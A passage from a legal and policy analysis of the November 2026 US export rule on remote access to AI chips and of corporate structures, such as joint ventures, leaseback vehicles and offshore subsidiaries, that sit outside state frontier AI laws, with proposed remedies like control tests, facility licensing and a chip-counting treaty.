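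Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so 757 H100s are below the threshold and 758 exceed it. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |

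This threshold is low. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples has about 1.58 billion TPP, or 132 times the threshold. At 40% efficiency, the 758 H100s needed to reach the threshold would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California. They draw about 1 megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. Even the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a licence.

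The threshold measures capacity, not the total computation a customer performs. A restricted company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it, while one that rents 800 for a week goes above it. What counts as "access" is less clear when a customer draws on a shared pool. For example, a customer might normally use 400 chips in a pool of 5,000 but be able to use 1,000 at busy times. The operator's safest approach would be to count 1,000 or set a firm limit in the customer's account.

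### Linked data centres

An operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings, because the rule adds up the access that restricted companies receive across "linked data centers". Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) quotes the definition of these as sites networked to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

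Suppose an operator has sites in Norway, Sweden and Finland and rents 300 H100s at each one to the same Chinese company. At 15,832 TPP per H100, each site supplies about 4.75 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the three sites are linked, their total is about 14.2 million TPP, so the rule applies. Any two of the sites would supply about 9.5 million, which is still below the threshold.

The definition has no maximum distance, unlike the proximity test in *Summit*, and no minimum link speed, unlike SB 1047's cluster test, so it is harder to avoid than either test.

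But it isn't clear how closely the sites must work together. The quoted definition joins its three elements with "and", so an operator could argue that its sites are not linked if they share work but don't replicate data. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) paraphrases it with "or", which would cover many more networks. Most large cloud companies do all three, so the difference matters more to smaller operators with a few loosely connected sites.

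The quoted definition also doesn't require the linked sites to have a common owner. If a reseller combined capacity from two unrelated landlords into one service, its customer would get as much computing power as if one company owned both sites. Both landlords might be unaware that the total exceeded 12 million TPP, but the reseller could know.

A bigger question is whether to add up the access of separate customers. Suppose the three Nordic sites each rent their 300 chips to a different Chinese company, and the three companies are unrelated. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule doesn't clearly resolve this. The rule measures the access a data centre provides to restricted "companies", and the plural favours adding them together. But the rule's purpose favours counting them separately, because three unrelated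 firms with 300 chips each can't train a model that needs 900.

Until BIS clarifies how to count computing power, a cautious operator has to add up what it supplies to all its restricted customers. Counted this way, a cloud company with 100 small Chinese customers using ten H100s each would be supplying 15.8 million TPP and would need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for public comments. The firm also advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computers that serve restricted companies separate from the rest.

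### The customer's customer

An operator's direct customer may be unrestricted but use the chips for a restricted company. BIS says in its introduction to the rule that section 744.24 covers access for a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company.

Training a model on behalf of a restricted company is the obvious case, because a Chinese developer that hired a Dubai firm to rent chips and train its model would benefit as much as if it had rented the chips itself. The condition on *providing* models is far broader. A French start-up might rent 1,000 H100s in Norway and sell access to its chatbot to dozens of European businesses, including the German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. Under a literal reading of the condition, the start-up is providing a model to a restricted company.

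It would be reasonable to count only the chips that serve the carmaker, which might be a handful. But the operator in Norway couldn't count them, because it can see that 1,000 chips are busy but can't see the start-up's customer list. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that operators may need to amend their contracts to get this information. Requiring reports only when restricted companies use more than an agreed share would be less intrusive than requiring every customer's name.

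### When nothing moves but the use changes

Export controls traditionally apply when goods cross a border or change hands. Under the November rule, they can also apply to chips that stay in the same rack, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence.

Suppose a Japanese company bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Japanese customers, and in 2027 it offers to rent 800 of them to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese company. The Japanese company must get a licence first, even though it imported the chips lawfully and no American company is involved in the rental. Suppliers must warn buyers of this requirement when they sell chips without a licence.

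A takeover could have the same effect. If a Chinese group bought a German company that was renting 2,000 H100s in Finland, the company would then have a restricted ultimate parent, even if its staff and workload stayed the same. An operator therefore has to keep checking who owns its customers after they open an account.

The duty can fall on anyone who possesses the chips, including someone who had no part in the original export. In a managed cloud or a bare-metal rental, the cloud provider normally possesses them. In colocation, the customer owns the chips, so it would be the obvious licence applicant if it rented them to others. A venture that owns only the building, as at Hyperion, has a good argument that it possesses no chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as also covering those "responsible for" the hardware, which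 might include a manager who runs chips that a financing vehicle owns.

### Presumed knowledge

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of that use, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding the facts. The November rule also specifies what a supplier must find out.

The supplier is expected to get information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which must cover direct and indirect ownership or control from restricted countries. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is prohibited unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead. For example, a server company that sells 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Spain and hears only that the data centre's customers are "confidential" should not ship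 them.

The rule puts pressure on data centres that BIS cannot easily inspect. An operator in Spain may care little about a letter from BIS, but it needs its next shipment of chips. Under the rule, the supplier's legal position depends on the operator's answers, so the supplier has a strong reason to insist on them.

The checks seem to cover more companies than the licence requirement does. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singapore lab and can veto its budget, but no Chinese company is the lab's ultimate parent. The data centre must ask about the investor, because the investor may have control. It is less certain whether the data centre needs a licence, since section 744.24 applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well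 as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the licence requirement as covering companies owned or controlled by people or companies in restricted countries.

BIS requires suppliers to ask broad questions because, National Law Review reports, it wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Otherwise, a Chinese group could sell 70% of its Singapore lab to friendly investors and keep control by contract. But if BIS wants such a lab to count as restricted, it would do better to say so in the licence requirement than to leave suppliers to infer it from the questions.

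### Existing rentals and the 90-day transition

Data centres that were providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

An operator must have the licence by then, so a slow decision by BIS could interrupt a service even if the operator applied promptly. The rule doesn't define "significant". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12-million threshold, but an operator supplying 11 million TPP can't be sure. Shipments already on their way on 19 November had a separate 30-day grace period.

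The threat of future restrictions may be more effective than a fine. A data centre that loses access to new chips will fall behind its competitors within a few years, wherever it is. BIS can therefore pressure foreign operators much as the European Commission can pressure foreign developers by threatening their access to the European market.

### American parents and data centres in the United States

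The November rule also uses the ultimate-parent test to exempt companies. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. A recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the quantity and TPP of the chips.

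An American cloud company can supply chips to a wholly owned subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence, while a local company that wants to serve the same customers needs one. A joint venture is harder to classify. If an American developer owned 20% of a Malaysian venture that bought chips, and a Singapore investment fund owned 80%, the venture's ultimate parent would probably not be American, even if the developer ran the site and used all the chips.

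The exemption doesn't cover rental to restricted companies. If the American company's Malaysian subsidiary rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer, section 744.24 applies to it as it would to anyone else.

The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have never been exported. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24, but it would need a licence for the same arrangement in Finland. Other laws may apply, such as sanctions on particular customers. Commerce's unfinished 2024 proposal on cloud customers would at least have identified the renter in Texas.

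On 20 November, a day after the rule took effect, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He had not yet told his staff about the idea, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) adds that he gave no rate, timetable or legal basis. The remarks did not change any rule, and such a tax would seem inconsistent with an exemption that makes it easier for American companies to build in Malaysia.

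### Were some rentals already illegal?

In its introduction to the November rule, BIS also reinterprets the 2023 test, which requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" that is restricted. BIS now says these words have always covered two situations besides delivery to the restricted company. In one, the restricted company is the real purchaser, even if it buys through someone else. In the other, it is the data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power.

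This gives two tests for rented chips, one based on a share of the data centre and the other on an absolute amount. They can give different answers:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one restricted company | Share | Aggregate TPP | 2023 test, as BIS now reads it | November 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 67% | 6.3 million | Licence | No licence |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 14.2 million | Licence | Licence |
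| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No licence | Licence |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | No licence | No licence |

If BIS is right about the first two rows, anyone who knowingly exported chips for such an arrangement without a licence since November 2023 broke the law. BIS advises companies in this position to make a voluntary self-disclosure. Steptoe adds that the interpretation raises doubts about renting bare-metal servers to Chinese customers, since the customer may be the only user.

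The text gives BIS some support. "For an entity" is broader than "to an entity", and a data centre built and equipped for a single Chinese tenant is, in an ordinary sense, for that tenant. But the 2023 rule didn't mention remote use or a 50% share, and companies had good reason to think renting was allowed.

The main reason was BIS's own advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. It issued this opinion in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS explained that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer received only the results of calculations.

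BIS's guidance from May 2025 is also hard to reconcile with its new position. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a policy statement on supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies. BIS called such supply a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. If the 2023 test had already prohibited these arrangements whenever the Chinese company was the main user, BIS would presumably have said so in the statement.

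Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "significant but contestable". That seems right, and perhaps generous to BIS. American courts are reluctant to punish a company under an interpretation without fair warning, so an old rental would be a weak case for a penalty unless the company had taken steps to hide its customer. Companies still have to decide for themselves whether to disclose past rentals, and a company that does could be admitting to a violation that a court might never have found.

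### Does BIS have the authority?

These controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS power over the export, reexport and transfer of *items*, but computing power delivered over a network is a service. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency believed it needed new authority to control remote access.

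BIS can answer that the November rule still regulates the chips, not the service. The agency has long required licences for otherwise unrestricted goods when the exporter knows they will be used for purposes such as a missile programme, and a condition on who may use a data centre's chips works similarly. Its position on later changes of use also has some basis, because the regulations already defined a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use.

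This argument works better for new shipments than for a data centre that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese customer since 2024. In the data centre's case, nothing is crossing a border and the use has not changed, so it is hard to identify an export or transfer for BIS to license. WilmerHale notes that the 90-day provision doesn't specify which prohibition such a licence would lift. BIS could still refuse licences for the operator's future chips, which is probably why the rule relies on the threat of future export restrictions rather than an immediate penalty.

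A company might find it hard to get a court to decide the question, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the procedures that companies normally use to challenge federal rules. The company could still argue that BIS had acted beyond its powers, or raise the point as a defence if BIS tried to penalise it, but few data centre operators would want to risk their supply of chips on the outcome.

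The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of this by extending export controls to foreign users who reach controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed it in January 2026, but IBTimes UK reports that the Senate had not done so by 22 November. If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse. Opponents of the rule could then argue that BIS had taken a power Congress declined to give it, though courts usually treat a bill's failure as weak evidence of what an earlier law means.

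## Which corporate structures fall outside these rules, and what would bring them in?

Five ordinary corporate structures can leave a developer, or the company that holds its computers, outside some or all of the frontier laws' duties. Each structure leaves one element of a legal definition unmet, such as control, revenue or territory. Using one of them is little evidence of a company's motives, because companies used all five long before these laws existed.

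Meta's Hyperion venture does not appear to have been designed to avoid SB 53. Arroyo and Benitez reported for Bloomberg in October 2025 that Morgan Stanley had begun working on the financing earlier that year. Lenders had already fought a bidding war over the deal by 5 September, as Bloomberg reported at the time, and Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until 29 September. The venture also would not help Meta avoid the heavier state duties, because Meta's own revenue is far above the $500 million threshold.

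### Five structures and the element that fails

**A joint venture without a controlling owner can stay below the $500 million revenue threshold even if its owners are far above it.** In July 2025 Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian investment group, planned a 50:50 venture to own a data centre near Narvik in Norway, with OpenAI as its first customer. Neither partner could outvote the other. A venture like this would be a frontier developer if it trained its own frontier model. Suppose it had $200 million in revenue and each owner had $20 billion. If neither owner controlled it, neither would be an affiliate, and only the venture's own $200 million would count towards the threshold. With a 51:49 split, the majority owner's $20 billion would normally count too.

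Equal shares are common when partners contribute similar amounts and neither will accept a junior role. In New York and Illinois, a regulator could argue that the two owners act in concert and control the venture as a group. That argument is plausible if an agreement commits them to vote together, but weaker if each only has a veto.

**A special-purpose vehicle that leases to the developer** falls outside these rules if it trains no models. The venture that owns Hyperion trains none, so only the developer that leases the campus has duties.

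The business reason for the structure is to raise money. Arroyo and Benitez report that Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, so debt supplied roughly nine-tenths of the total. Fortune adds that the bonds yielded 6.58%, close to the rate on much riskier debt, despite an A+ credit rating that reflects Meta's backing. Each extra percentage point of interest on $27 billion costs $270 million a year, while the penalty for violating SB 53 is at most $1 million, so avoiding the penalty would not justify the extra interest.

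Meta leaves the vehicle out of its group accounts, but whether Meta controls it is debatable. EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the decision but flagged it as a "critical audit matter", meaning an especially difficult judgement, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a finance magazine. Basis Point Insight's *Who Owes What and Whose Debt Is It?*, a commentary on the deal, describes Meta as keeping operational control. A vehicle can also own the chips. ARPU's *Why Is Meta Selling Its AI Factories Before They're Even Built?*, a newsletter article, mentions reports that xAI planned to rent chips from such a vehicle.

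**A minority-funded laboratory.** Investors' money does not count as revenue. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If a lab in that position trained a frontier model, and no investor controlled the lab, it would not be a large frontier developer and would avoid the heavier duties. Labs usually have this structure because founders want to keep control and investors want to spread their risk.

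Selling a frontier model to another company may take it outside these rules. A buyer that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer in California or New York, even if it offers the purchased model to millions of people. The seller is still a frontier developer because it did the training. But the New York State Senate's text of the 2026 amendments requires a framework for the developer's own frontier models and reports of incidents involving "its" models, so after a complete sale the seller can argue that the model is no longer its own. Labs have ordinary reasons to sell models, such as insolvency or dropping a product line, and corporate groups often keep their intellectual property in one company. If the buyer acquires the developer itself, the acquired company still holds the model and owes the duties.

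**An offshore subsidiary.** A Singapore subsidiary that trains a model and sells it only in Asia is outside the territorial reach of New York's act, whoever owns the subsidiary. Cheap electricity, local customers and local investors are all good reasons to build there. The act applies in the same way to an American lab that serves New Yorkers wherever its rented chips are located, although officials would find it much harder to gather evidence abroad.

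### When courts look past a separate company

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998, reproduced by FindLaw), the US Supreme Court affirmed that a parent company is generally not liable for what its subsidiary does. Courts make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil, when the owners misuse the company for wrongful purposes, most notably fraud. The details vary by state, but judges typically look for mixed bank accounts, neglected records and too little money to meet foreseeable debts, and usually also want to see an injustice. Neither owning all the shares nor sharing directors is enough.

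Hyperion's owner would be a poor target, since it has billions in assets, its own lenders and a majority investor independent of Meta. A lab that moved its model into a shell company with $1 million, then treated the shell's bank account as its own, would be much more exposed.

Veil-piercing is also of limited use for regulating AI compute. It makes an owner liable when its company breaches a duty, but the frontier laws place no duties on a subsidiary that only holds chips. A court that pierced such a subsidiary's veil would therefore find no violation to attribute to the parent.

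*Bestfoods* offers another route, which doesn't involve disregarding the subsidiary. The case concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, where investigators had found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste. From 1965 to 1972 the plant belonged to a wholly owned subsidiary of CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods. The federal government sued CPC under CERCLA, a 1980 law that makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay for cleaning them up.

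The trial court held CPC liable as an operator, largely because CPC had chosen the subsidiary's board and filled senior posts with its own people. An appeals court disagreed by seven votes to six, holding that CPC would be liable only if it had run the plant in the subsidiary's place or alongside it as a kind of joint venturer, or if the court could pierce the corporate veil.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches. The trial court should have examined CPC's relationship with the plant instead of its relationship with the subsidiary. A parent that itself runs a plant is liable for its own conduct, whoever owns the plant. An operator, for this purpose, must manage, direct or conduct operations specifically related to pollution, or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

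The Court then distinguished running a plant from ordinary supervision. A parent may monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming an operator. When an officer serves both companies, courts presume that the officer's decisions for the subsidiary are the subsidiary's own. That presumption weakens as the officer's conduct departs from normal corporate behaviour, and it doesn't apply to someone who works only for the parent.

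CPC had such a person in G.R.D. Williams, its director of governmental and environmental affairs, who held no position at the subsidiary but issued instructions on how it should answer regulators. The Court thought this was enough to reopen the question and sent the case back. In 2001 the trial court found that Williams had not run the plant and that CPC was not liable, which shows how hard the test can be to meet.

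### What would it mean to run a cluster?

If a law on AI compute placed duties on operators, *Bestfoods* would suggest looking for whoever directs the operations that the law is about. For the security of model weights, a parent company would probably be running its subsidiary's cluster if the parent's own staff:

- decided who received administrator rights on the machines that store the weights
- approved connections between the cluster and the internet
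- decided whether to shut machines down after a break-in, or whether to report it

It would not be enough to approve the budget for 100,000 chips, require every subsidiary to follow a group security policy, or read monthly reports on how heavily the chips were used.

Many technology groups have one central team that administers all their machines. If the parent employs that team, the parent would often be an operator under this test. The parent could avoid this by moving the team into the subsidiary, but that would be a minor loophole if the law also binds subsidiaries, because the subsidiary would then have both the duty and the people who can carry it out.

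A researcher who submits a training job uses the cluster but doesn't run it, because the researcher doesn't control the locks or the network. A customer would not become the operator just by sending a lot of work, or even by having the power to decide what the cluster is for. Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020), a law firm's newsletter, discusses a case about a Second World War chromium plant. The US government had regulated chromium production and controlled its distribution, but the Third Circuit held that the government was not an operator because it had not directed the plant's waste operations.

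The same reasoning makes Brent Mayo's job titles important at Southaven. He worked for xAI and also had authority to sign documents for MZX, so a court might presume that he signed those documents for MZX alone. His letter about "our property", written as a representative of xAI, supports the opposite view. Evidence that xAI employees with no role at MZX decided when the turbines ran would help the NAACP more.

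The *Bestfoods* test suits leaseback sites such as Hyperion, where Meta could be the operator because it manages the campus. But the case interprets the word "operate" in a different statute, and the state frontier laws place no duties on a cluster's operator. A legislature would have to add such duties before the test could apply.

### Which remedies reach which structures?

Legislators and researchers have proposed several remedies, and American law on banks and nuclear plants offers models for others. The table lists each remedy as if it were the only change to a law otherwise like New York's.

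| Remedy | Joint venture with no controller | Vehicle leasing to developer | Minority-funded lab | Buyer of a model | Offshore subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability for abusive structures | Only if abusive | Only if abusive | No | Only if abusive | Only if abusive |
| Duties follow a transferred model | No | No | No | Yes, if the seller keeps no rights | No |
| Bank-style control test | Yes | Adds an affiliate but no duty | Sometimes | Only within a group | No |
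| $1 billion research-spending test | If it spends enough | No | If it spends enough | If it spends enough | Only with a local link |
| Licence for large clusters | Yes | Yes, through the operator | Yes, or its host | Where it uses a large cluster | Only if the host country licenses |
| Treaty that counts chips | Yes | Yes, if chips are there | Yes, or its host | Where it uses enough chips | If the host country joins |

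### Shared liability for abusive structures

SB 1047's clause on corporate formalities is section 22606(c)(2) of the enrolled text, the version the California Legislature sent to the governor. It differs from ordinary veil-piercing in two useful ways. It covers "affiliated entities", which would include sister companies as well as parents, though the bill doesn't define the term. It also applies when a corporate structure would frustrate a court order, not only when it would prevent someone from collecting money. If a lab had put its shutdown controls in a sister company to keep courts from ordering the lab to use them, the clause might have reached that company.

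The condition that companies acted "purposely and unreasonably" protects most investors and lenders, but it is also the clause's main weakness. Limiting liability is a normal reason to form a company, and a memo proposing a new subsidiary might list protection from lawsuits alongside lower taxes and cheaper loans. A prosecutor would have to show that the company sought that protection both purposely and unreasonably. The clause also applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by law", so a cautious court might conclude that it adds little to veil-piercing.

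New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in March 2025, had a nearly identical clause, but lawmakers removed it before passing the bill that June. The clause mattered more then because the fine for a first violation could have reached 5% of the cost of the lab's training compute, or $25 million on $500 million of compute. The maximum for a first violation is now $1 million. Any company able to train a frontier model can pay that, so its corporate structure would rarely keep the state from collecting the fine. Reviving the clause makes sense mainly if the legislature also raises the penalties or lets courts order a developer to act.

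### Duties that follow the model

The RAISE Act as first passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), explicitly covered the sale of frontier models. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the buyer became the "large developer" and took over the duties, even if it had never trained a model and regardless of how much it had spent.

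This is a sensible way to address a gap, because a seller can't monitor a model it no longer has. A seller that kept some rights would have remained responsible, so there would always have been a responsible party, but that party might have had little power over the model. If a lab sold everything except a small right to use the model in its own research, the buyer could run the model for the public while the lab kept all the duties.

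A lab could also have abused the transfer clause by transferring every right to a sister company with no money, which would then have been the responsible developer. The bill as introduced had the formalities clause to deal with this, but the version that passed had only the transfer clause.

The 2026 amendments removed the transfer clause by repealing the whole article and replacing it with a text modelled on California's SB 53. Governor Hochul had complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The clause may have been dropped simply because SB 53 has no equivalent. The only remaining rule on transfers is a duty to renew the ownership disclosure afterwards.

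A better version of these rules would impose duties on anyone who takes over a frontier model's weights and decides how to deploy them. If the buyer were an affiliate, the seller would stay responsible too. The objection is that ordinary customers sometimes receive weights under licence, and most can't assess catastrophic risk. The law could exclude customers that have no right to modify or resell the model, and models that anyone can already download.

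### A wider test of control

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 makes a company answerable for a bank that it "controls", and its definition is much broader than majority ownership. A company controls a bank if any of these is true:

- It can vote 25% or more of any class of the bank's voting shares.
- It controls the election of most of the directors.
- The Federal Reserve finds, after giving it a chance to be heard, that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

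An investor with less than 5% of a company's votes is presumed not to control it. Between 5% and 25%, under a 2020 Federal Reserve rule, control also depends on other links between the two. For example, the Fed presumes control if an investor has 15% of the votes and its business with the company accounts for 2% of the company's annual revenue or expenses. The investor can try to rebut that presumption.

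These tests would change several of the earlier results. Each owner of a 50:50 venture would control it. At Hyperion, the Blue Owl funds would control the venture through their 80% stake. Meta probably would too, because it owns 20% and will supply essentially all the venture's revenue as rent. Unlike under the export rules' 50% test, more than one company can count as controlling the same venture.

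A control test like the Fed's would matter most for labs that depend on a cloud provider. If a provider held 16% of a lab's votes and sold it $600 million of computing, and the lab's total expenses were $1.5 billion, those sales would make up 40% of the lab's expenses, far above the 2% level. The provider would presumably count as an affiliate, and its revenue would make the lab a large developer. A provider could avoid much of this by taking shares without votes, as Google had done at Anthropic by 2025. The Fed's rule covers such holdings only partly, because it presumes control when an investor owns a third or more of the total equity.

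A wide affiliate test is much easier to justify for counting revenue than for making investors liable. The state frontier laws count an affiliate's revenue but place no obligations on the affiliate itself. The usual objection to a wide test is that it deters passive investors. A pension fund with 26% of a lab might have no wish to run it, and might sell shares just to avoid being an affiliate. This is a serious concern in banking, because a company that controls a bank comes under Federal Reserve supervision and must give up most non-financial businesses.

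The outcome of a "controlling influence" test is also hard to predict. Before 2020, investors often needed specialist lawyers to work out what the Fed would accept. New York's Department of Financial Services already applies ownership tests to banks and insurers, so it would have less to learn than California's attorney general.

### Entity-based regulation

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would decide whom to regulate based on the company rather than its models. Their sample wording covers anyone that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could then address all of the company's risky activities, and could include protecting its algorithms and checking for disloyal staff.

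A spending test would bring in a minority-funded lab with no sales. It would also avoid many disputes over training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out recomputed work and discarded branches would let developers hide substantial parts of a model's development. A spending test would include failed training runs because the lab still has to pay for them.

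Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a developer might divide its spending among several companies. They reply that other areas of law already deal with this:

- Corporate law has veil-piercing.
- Bankruptcy courts sometimes pool the assets and debts of related companies ("substantive consolidation").
- Labour law can treat several companies as one employer if they share ownership, management and operations.
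- Banking law has its tests of common control.

They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to evade the rules in bad faith would be obvious.

Veil-piercing and bankruptcy law can deal with the most blatant cases, but they mostly operate after something has gone wrong, whereas a safety law has to identify its subjects beforehand. The sample wording refers to "an individual or entity" and doesn't add companies together, so three sister companies spending $400 million each would all be outside it. Adding the phrase "together with its affiliates" from the state laws would solve this more reliably than any of the court doctrines.

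Even then, a lab could understate its research spending by renting chips below cost from an associated company that falls just short of being an affiliate. Suppose that company owns $3 billion of chips with a five-year life, which cost it $600 million a year, and the lab spends $500 million on other research costs. At full cost, the lab's research spending is $1.1 billion, but if the chip owner charges only $300 million in rent, the lab's accounts show $800 million. SB 1047 had a workable answer to a similar problem. It valued training compute at average market prices for cloud computing.

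A spending test could also miss dangerous models from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but argue that the leading developers would still need their own rules. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators can identify the large companies to watch by tracking the resources they need for pretraining, the initial stage of training on huge amounts of data. If progress depends less on scaling up pretraining, regulations built around it face serious problems. So far the leaders still stand out by what they spend, as Anthropic's $15 billion a year for Memphis suggests, but that could change.

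In 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry. This trigger would follow the risk more closely than a spending figure. But Ball and Ramakrishnan had already argued that such triggers could discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring more regulation. Their objection seems strong if the trigger depends on the developer's own tests, but weaker if the government does the testing.

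Two other 2026 proposals focus on enforcing rules against developers. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for enforceable federal standards, arguing that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises. An essay in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to obey. The organisation could enforce its rules directly, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect such a body either to serve the industry or to overregulate it.

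None of these triggers puts duties on a landlord that does no AI research. A self-regulatory body could partly make up for this by forbidding its members to lease from landlords that refuse inspections.

### A licence for the facility

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear regulation as the strict end of what an entity-based law could require, without endorsing it. A nuclear plant needs an operating licence specific to its site, and its operator must undergo continuous inspection and meet requirements for staff clearances and training. The equivalent for AI would be a licence to run a cluster above a certain size, with conditions on security, record-keeping and inspectors' access. The operator would need the licence whether the cluster belonged to a lab, a joint venture or a financing vehicle.

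The strongest argument for licensing is that officials could check the site before anyone put valuable weights there. Inspectors would also have a right to enter, which the state frontier laws don't give them. The drawbacks are delay and a great deal of official discretion. SpaceX says its first cluster at Colossus II came online in 91 days, and licensing could easily take longer. Large companies would cope better than small ones, and a government with few AI specialists might end up checking paperwork.

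Landlords could fairly object to a licence that makes them responsible for models they can't inspect. The law could put the duties on whoever runs the cluster and require the landlord only to admit inspectors and report break-ins. At Hyperion, Meta would then need the licence, and the venture, as landlord, would have only those two duties.

In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable under CERCLA merely because it could influence how the borrower handled waste. After banks complained, Congress limited lenders' liability in 1996 to those that actually take part in managing a site. A law on clusters could exempt lenders that don't take part in managing them from the start.

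Nuclear law shows that strict licensing and outside finance can coexist. Federal rules let a lender take a mortgage over a nuclear plant without individual approval, but the lender can't take possession until it has a licence or the regulator approves a transfer. In 1985 and 1986, Public Service Company of New Mexico sold parts of its interest in the Palo Verde nuclear station to investors and leased them back, much as Meta will lease Hyperion. The utility remained a licensee, and the plant's licences barred the investors from controlling the licensees.

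Chips are worse collateral than reactors, however, because they lose value quickly. If a lender seized $3 billion of chips that lose a quarter of their value each year, a six-month wait for a licence would cost it about $375 million. Export controls already raise similar problems. The law firm Dechert's guide *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that November's rule can affect a foreign data centre's revenue and the value of a lender's collateral. It advises lenders to examine a project's customers and write conditions about licences into their loans. This adds cost, but large lenders already do similar work on tenants and construction permits. Fast approval for selling seized chips to an existing licence holder would solve much of the remaining problem.

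### Counting chips, whoever owns them

An international agreement could leave ownership out of its definitions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. It would require governments to locate clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and put them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The same rule would apply whether a cluster belonged to a lab, a fund or a foreign subsidiary.

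Chips suit this approach because they are physical objects, few companies can make the advanced ones, and large clusters need a lot of electricity. The American export rule from November already adds up computing power across linked data centres, but it counts only computing power supplied to restricted companies, while MIRI's draft would apply to everyone.

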